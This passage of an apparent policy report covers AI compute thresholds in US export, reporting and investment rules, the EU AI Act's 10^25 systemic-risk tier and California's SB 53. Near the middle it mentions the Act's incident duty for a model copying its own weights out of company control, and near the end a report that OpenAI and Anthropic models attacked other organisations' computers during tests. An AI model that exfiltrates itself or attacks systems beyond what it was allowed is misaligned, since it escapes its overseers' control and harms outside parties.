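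If Congress renews the act, a future administration could bring back reporting quickly, perhaps without a new executive order. In 2024 the bureau based its authority on the act and on Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under the act to Commerce and other departments. Trump did not revoke that order, and the Congressional Research Service still treated it as current in August 2026. The bureau had also planned to send its AI questions under an existing approval for industry surveys. By the bureau's reasoning, Commerce could survey AI developers again and choose any threshold.

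The bureau is still surveying other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in defence production. Newsroom America files the story under the Defense Production Act.

An AI company could challenge a new demand in court, since no court has decided whether the act covers this kind of reporting. But the government's position is stronger than it was in 2023, because administrations of both parties have now treated the act as applying to AI. When the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, it wanted much more than information. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) excerpts an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the likely use of the act's compulsion powers "an enormous escalation" from Biden's approach. *What to know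 about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Associated Press, 2026) cites Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, who said the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. A request for test results would be a far smaller step, and it has a precedent. But if it again rested only on a president's instructions, the next president could end it just as easily.

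## Federal compute figures in export and investment rules

Two federal rules with compute figures, separate from the reporting duty that Trump revoked, took effect in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the weights of the largest models abroad, but Commerce never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026. A Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies uses three compute figures and is still in force. Neither rule imposed a duty on American developers merely for training a large model.

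### The export control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, and published it in the Federal Register on January 15 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips. According to the CNA news article *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, it divided countries into three tiers. Allies could receive unlimited chips, countries of concern could receive none, and much of the world faced limits.

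The rule also added model weights to the Commerce Control List, which identifies the goods and technology subject to export controls. The new entry, 4E091, covered the parameters of any AI model trained with "10^26 or more" operations, according to the National Law Review. The total included operations from pre-training and any later training. The entry would therefore have covered the hypothetical model from the first section, whether or not its two stages counted as one run.

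An exporter needed a licence for every country. The bureau would presume approval for a group of allied countries and presume denial everywhere else. Because the control applied to the weights, a developer would have needed a licence to install its model in a foreign data centre, but not to run it in the United States for foreign customers.

Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). This could have caused trouble for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers, so the bureau exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the favoured countries.

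In AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the bureau warned cloud companies about customers from outside the favoured countries. If such a customer rented computers to train a model that 4E091 would cover, the bureau saw a substantial risk that the weights would be exported without a licence. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export them. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

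The bureau gave a reason for using compute, unlike the 2023 order. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It worried that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. These concerns explain why the bureau wanted to control the strongest models, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26.

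### Open weights and the moving figure

The control did not apply to published weights. American export rules generally do not cover published technology, and a licence requirement would achieve little once anyone could download the model. Oddly, a developer who needed a licence to send a model privately to one customer in India, for example, could post the same model online for the whole world, including China, without one.

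*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this and other exemptions made 4E091 largely symbolic. That is right for developers willing to publish their models, but too strong for companies that make their money by selling access to a secret model. Publishing the weights would give away their product, so they would have needed licences to run their best models abroad.

The bureau intended 10^26 to be temporary. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the control as applying "initially" at that level. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts 10^26 at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so with ordinary growth many models would soon have exceeded it. The exemption for published weights gave the bureau another reason to raise the figure over time. Once a published model was as good as a closed one, restricting the closed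 one's export would no longer deny a foreign government much.

### From non-enforcement to formal repeal

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The department said the rule's requirements "would have stifled American innovation", in a statement quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

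The rule remained law despite news reports that it was gone, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It noted that Commerce had published two versions, one saying that the department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a new rulemaking. In May 2026, a year after the announcement, the GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect.

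The GAO also decided that the refusal to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The more practical worry for exporters was that a future administration might enforce the old requirements against them. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute. A company that relied on the press release would have had a good defence, but could not have been certain it would succeed.

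Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. According to CNA, the draft would have required foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration.

The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency takes comments. The rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, but keeps a few provisions on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also deletes a companion provision that extended the weight control to certain models made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By then, the control on weights had been in the regulations for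 22 months, and Commerce had never enforced it.

The US government still has export powers over AI models after the threshold's removal. In June 2026, it used such powers against models that developers had already released, and it did not rely on a compute figure to do so.

### What the new export rule counts

The November rule also has a numerical threshold, but it applies to chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy.

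The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across all the chips involved. The bureau calculates each chip's score by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800 in both the 16-bit format Meta used for Llama 3.1 and the faster 8-bit format, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The measure avoids the ambiguity over number formats in Biden's cluster threshold.

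By this measure, the new limit is about 760 H100s, whereas reaching Biden's cluster threshold took at least 50,000. At the speed Meta's engineers reached, 760 chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and about ten years to perform 10^26. The rule is therefore much stricter than a ban on renting enough chips for a frontier training run. It applies whether the customer trains models or only runs them, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content.

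WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duties fall on suppliers of the hardware and on anyone who later possesses it, including foreign data centre operators. Those already providing "significant" computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. An American data centre company with such customers could also need a licence, but an American developer would not need one to train its own model, whatever the model's size.

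It is unclear whether the bureau has the power to do all this. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could treat that support as evidence that existing law does not give the bureau this authority.

### Investment in Chinese AI companies

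The Treasury rule started with an August 2023 executive order in which Biden declared a national emergency over the development of sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". The resulting regulation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), is usually called Part 850, after its place in the federal code. It took effect on January 2, 2025 and covers investments in companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI.

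For AI, the investor's duty depends partly on how much compute the Chinese company used to train its system. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, gives these figures:

| Training compute of the Chinese company's AI system | Consequence for the American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations | Must notify Treasury, unless the investment is barred |
| More than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
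| More than 10^25 operations | May not invest |

An American fund does not need Treasury's permission to buy shares in a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^24 operations, but it must notify Treasury. If the model used 2 × 10^25 operations, the fund cannot buy the shares.

Treasury set the notification threshold at 10^23 operations, the lowest of the figures it had proposed. The model with 8 billion parameters mentioned in the first section, which is small by current standards, used an estimated 1.7 × 10^24 operations, 17 times as many. If a Chinese company had used that much compute to train a system mainly on biological sequences, Americans could not invest in the company. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, so nearly any company that trains language models from scratch would exceed the threshold.

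These figures are far below the 10^26 that Biden used for American developers, but they serve a different purpose. The investment rule is meant to keep American money and expertise from helping a rival catch up, and a Chinese company can catch up with much less than 10^26. For biological data, Treasury's figure for barred investments is a tenth of its general one, while the figure in Biden's order was a thousandth.

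According to the law firm Robinson Cole, the barred categories also include AI systems designed or used for military purposes, government intelligence or mass surveillance, regardless of the compute used to train them. The National Law Review describes an exemption for a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial use. Without the exemption, an investment in a Chinese retailer that had adapted a large published model for its staff might have counted as an investment in an AI developer.

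The rule applies to "U.S. persons". Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* defines these as citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. They need to know how much compute another company used, which is harder than applying a threshold to their own model, as a developer does. An investor can ask for records before signing, but one who gets no answer has to rely on a rough outside estimate.

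### What the 2026 defence act changed

Congress wrote the investment programme into law in December 2025 by including the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, in the annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18. Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025) says that the act "codifies and broadens" the existing programme. It covers countries beyond China and more kinds of technology.

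Most of the practical effect depends on regulations that Treasury must write. Pillsbury puts the deadline at 450 days after the signing, or March 13, 2027. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says Treasury's choices could widen or narrow parts of the programme, so the compute figures may change. Part 850 continues to apply with its present figures until new regulations replace it.

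The act makes the programme more durable than the reporting duty was. Like that duty, Part 850 rested on an executive order, but a president would now need Congress to abolish the programme. Hogan Lovells describes the new provisions as an amendment to section 721 of the Defense Production Act, a permanent section of that law. They should therefore survive even if Congress lets the law's temporary sections expire on December 11, 2026.

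### Whether a federal compute threshold remains

No US federal rule now requires a company to report, test or secure a model because its training passed a certain number of operations. The common statement that the United States no longer has a federal compute threshold is therefore correct about the duties of American developers.

Federal law still contains compute thresholds, because Treasury's Part 850 makes legal duties depend on 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. An American AI company could come under these thresholds by buying a stake in a Chinese developer, but only the Chinese developer's training compute would count. If the American company trained a model with 10^27 operations in Texas, it would have nothing to file with Treasury.

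## The European Union: presumed systemic risk above 10^25

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. They also apply to American developers that offer such a model to customers in Europe, even though US federal law imposes no duties on them for training it.

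Articles 51 to 55 of the Act contain the main rules. In July 2025, the European Commission explained how it applies them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently may have to defend its reading in court.

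The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere. It places a model on the market by offering it in the EU as a download, through a paid API or in a chatbot, or by using it internally if that use is essential to a service for others.

### The two tiers

The Act's lower tier covers general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no compute threshold. The Commission added one in its guidelines because many small developers would otherwise have struggled to tell whether the Act covered them. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text.

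That is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission checked eight small models and got estimates from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the Act was not meant to cover several of its original examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

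The lower figure is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers in this tier must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative.

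The upper tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended up to July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The open-source exemptions do not apply to models in this tier.

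Llama 3.1 405B is therefore in the upper tier, and the 8-billion-parameter model from the first section is in the lower one.

### Why 10^25 and not 10^26

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's timetable. They reached their final agreement in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden signed his executive order with its threshold of 10^26.

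The negotiators did not publish a derivation of their lower number. Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, calls for an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust over time (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A year after the deal, the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing.

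That purpose probably explains most of the tenfold difference, though this is an inference. The White House wanted a threshold that no existing system had reached. The EU defined its upper tier by comparison with the best existing models, so a threshold above all of them would have left that tier empty. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-4 was already above 10^25.

### What goes into the total

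Recital 111 counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and lists exceptions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
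| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that stays private, including output the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training the "teacher" in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

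Reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold because it updates the model's parameters. An operation counts the same in every number format, which avoids the ambiguity in Biden's cluster threshold.

Providers apply the full rule when checking whether a model belongs in the upper tier. For the 10^23 figure, they count only the compute that directly updates parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. This takes 7.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. Some of the training text came from a larger model with 200 billion parameters. That model generated 5 trillion tokens, and the company kept one trillion. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so generating the text took 2 × 10^24 operations. All of these count, including those used for the four trillion discarded tokens. Reinforcement learning adds another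 10^24, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

If the company had published the generated text, the same model's total would have been 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet, but much less for the company that generated the synthetic data.

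Excluding the compute used to train the teacher model is a bigger concession. The Commission's draft had counted it, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supported that choice. Under the final rule, a company could train a teacher with 10^26 operations, never release it, and use its outputs to train a much smaller model. Only the compute for generating those outputs and training the smaller model would count, even if the smaller model performed nearly as well as the teacher.

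The Commission lets providers calculate the total from the model's size and data or from chip usage, as long as they record their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The two methods disagreed by 17% for Llama 3.1 405B, so the allowance is realistic for a well-documented run. But it also means that a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations, and so has no duty to notify, may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

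### Notice before training begins

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second case matters more in practice, because companies plan their compute before training starts.

The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they start the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring the total, even after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later updates as part of the same model. Several rounds of additional training could push a released model over the threshold.

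The notice can be short. It must give a compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider made it. Biden's order required far more in the report itself, including security measures and test results. EU regulators get most of that information through the duties that follow the notice.

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model anyway. In that case the duties date back to when the model met the condition, so the provider can't delay them by not notifying.

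Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore can't look up which models the Commission treats as covered, and a company that builds on a model has to ask the model's provider.

### Arguing that a model does not belong

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. Biden's order had no such procedure for models above its interim threshold.

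A provider's most promising argument against the presumption is that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission asks for actual or forecast test results, along with details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The provider has the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model is above 10^25, so the presumption should be easier to rebut for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

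The Commission judges whether a model is among the "most advanced" relative to the current field. A model that would have led in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026, and its provider can use this to argue against the presumption of systemic risk. This makes the 10^25 threshold less burdensome than it looks, at least for companies willing to make that argument separately for each model.

A provider cannot get a model out of the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards. If the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, it stays in that tier even if it has been trained to refuse. The provider can use the safeguards only as evidence that it is reducing the risk, which the Act requires anyway.

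The procedure favours the Commission in other ways. The duties apply while the provider waits for an answer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to give one. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider is released only from then on, and must notify again if the facts change substantially. But if the Commission intends to refuse, it must first show the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

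### Designation below the threshold

The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 for the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the criteria for designation, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. The Commission can also consider test results and a model's reach. Designation allows the Act to cover the distilled model described above, and any other model that is more capable than one would expect from its operation count.

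The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. Six months after the decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has reasons that have arisen since then. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models designated in this way. A provider whose model exceeded 10^25 is supposed to make its argument when it notifies the Commission.

Designation depends on officials noticing the model, and they may have little information about it. A provider whose model is below 10^25 sends no notice, and providers of open-source models in the lower tier need not prepare technical documentation. The compute threshold avoids this problem because a provider whose model reaches it must notify officials.

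### Training another company's model further

When a company further trains a published model, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicator is whether the additional training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train the model further would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and have to notify the Commission. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 would not, although that much compute would put a model trained from scratch over the 10^25 threshold.

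The Commission chose a relative figure because every parameter takes part in the training, so the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have been easier to reach with large models than with small ones.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead: 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. Secrecy by the original developer can therefore make the rule stricter for companies that modify its model. If Meta had published nothing about Llama and outsiders could not estimate its compute, the limit for anyone training it further would have been about a quarter of the limit based on its actual compute.

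The one-third rule only partly solves a problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* raised in 2023, in which one developer publishes a model just below a threshold and another pushes it over. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the second company added 28% of the original compute, so by this indicator it is not a provider. The original developer is not responsible for the change either. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is not a strict limit.

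It is also unclear how to treat a series of small changes. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, advises companies to keep a running total because the Act emphasises cumulative compute. Two rounds of training at 20% each would then count as 40%.

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it acknowledged that few modifications were likely to use a third of the original model's training compute. If a company's modification does reach that threshold, its documentation duties cover only the changes it made. Its safety duties are not limited to those changes, because the Commission assumes that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks.

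### The added duties

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties on top of those in the lower tier. The Commission summarises them as follows:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
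- protect the model and the computers it runs on

The first of these closes a gap in Biden's order, which did not require companies to run any tests.

"Systemic risk" in the Act means large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the Commission's examples: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, humans losing control of a model, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

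The duties apply throughout a model's life, which in the Commission's view begins at the start of the large pre-training run, so a provider cannot wait until shortly before release to consider risk. The incident duty covers theft of the weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. Biden's order had treated such self-copying as a subject for testing.

### The Code of Practice

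The Act describes these duties only in general terms, without specifying which tests to run or how secure the computers must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies specific measures they can follow to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

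Meta still has to obey the Act. The Commission expects a company that has not signed the code to explain how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its measures with the code's point by point. Such a company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code, and it may reduce fines for those that have carried out their commitments.

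Despite these advantages, a company that follows the code is not legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, formal technical standards that will eventually replace the code.

### Dates and fines

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines |
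| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 |

Companies had two weeks from August 2, 2025, to notify the Commission of any model above 10^25 that they had already trained or were planning, and intended to release later. For the following year, the duties were law, but the Commission could not penalize violations. Older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, have until 2027 to comply. Llama's provider does not have to retrain it to correct something that can no longer be changed.

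The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros.

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. For a large American company, losing access to European customers could cost more than the fine.

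The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models or change the 10^25 threshold. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law, known as the digital omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to December 2027.

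### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission had already been holding these dialogues, and receiving information from providers, during the year without enforcement.

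Soares reports that researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission also had political reasons to be careful, because President Trump had just threatened the EU over a large fine on Google under a different law.

The enforcement staff is small for the size of the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7, reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts can help, and the Commission has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from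 companies that build on other firms' models.

The AI Office took the first formal step within a month, when it sent requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The Office sent two sets, which correspond roughly to the Act's two tiers.

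One set concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The duty to publish these summaries applies in the lower tier, so many of these companies may only have models far below 10^25.

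The Commission did not initially name any recipients. The Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an incident that became public only days before the Commission's new powers began.

These requests come before any formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can itself evaluate the model. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the Commission's detailed draft rules for such evaluations, including how to choose independent experts, and for the proceedings that lead to fines.

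### Whether the threshold will move

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it, without going through the full legislative process again. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

Pressure to raise the threshold started before the duties applied. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision, so the idea did not come only from those who wanted less regulation.

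In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although experts expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The official text of July 2026 still has the original number.

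Whether the threshold should rise or fall as technology improves depends on which models the regulator wants to cover. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so the regulator would have to lower the threshold over time to keep covering every model at that level. Covering only the leading models would require raising it, because their developers keep using more compute.

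The Act's definition favours raising the threshold, since high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly, because a fixed level of ability is increasingly hard to track through compute.

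If the Commission raised the threshold, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could leave the upper tier, even though a competitor's release of a stronger model would not make it any safer. Its provider would then no longer have to test it or report incidents, unless officials designated it. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 avoids that, but means that providers that are not really at the frontier must either take on the full set of duties or prove to the Commission that they should be exempt.

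## California: the 10^26 line in SB 53

California put a 10^26 threshold into state law in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the federal one. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its requirements for developers concern publishing and reporting. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with the same compute threshold, a year earlier.

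### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while Biden's order was in force. He used the federal figure of 10^26 operations, but the bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the developer would calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Fine-tuned versions of a covered model had their own cost test of $10 million.

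In 2024 the two tests covered nearly the same models, because a run of 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same run costs about $63 million in 2026, below the $100 million minimum, so the bill would no longer have covered a model that size. A state agency could have reset the compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million would have stayed. As computing got cheaper, the dollar test would increasingly have determined which models were covered.

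For models above the line, SB 1047 would have required much more than Biden's order did. Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or $12.5 million and $37.5 million for a $125 million run.

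Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He vetoed it in late September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he objected to the threshold because a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and so applied strict standards to even a large system's basic functions.

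The first objection is a reason to cover more models, but the second is a reason to regulate fewer uses. Neither seems to have determined the choice of threshold, since a year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 figure and no test of how a model is used. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers above the threshold.

### Narrowing SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes one of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, as a prominent opponent of SB 1047. The group's final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025. It advised that lawmakers should be able to change both the metric and the number later, whatever threshold they chose.

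Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which the legislature then narrowed. In an early round of amendments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test of $100 million a year to spare small start-ups. (The $100 million in SB 1047 was the cost of training one model, not annual revenue.) Later amendments, published by early September, narrowed the bill much more.

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | As enacted |
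|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Changing the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
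| Risk assessments for models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The amendments also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. They limited several kinds of reportable incident to incidents that caused actual harm, a change that became important in the summer of 2026.

According to the committee's analysis, the cuts were meant to answer the bill's opponents. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says tech industry lobbying weakened the bill. Some of the industry, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it in September, while Anthropic supported it. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

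### What counts towards 10^26

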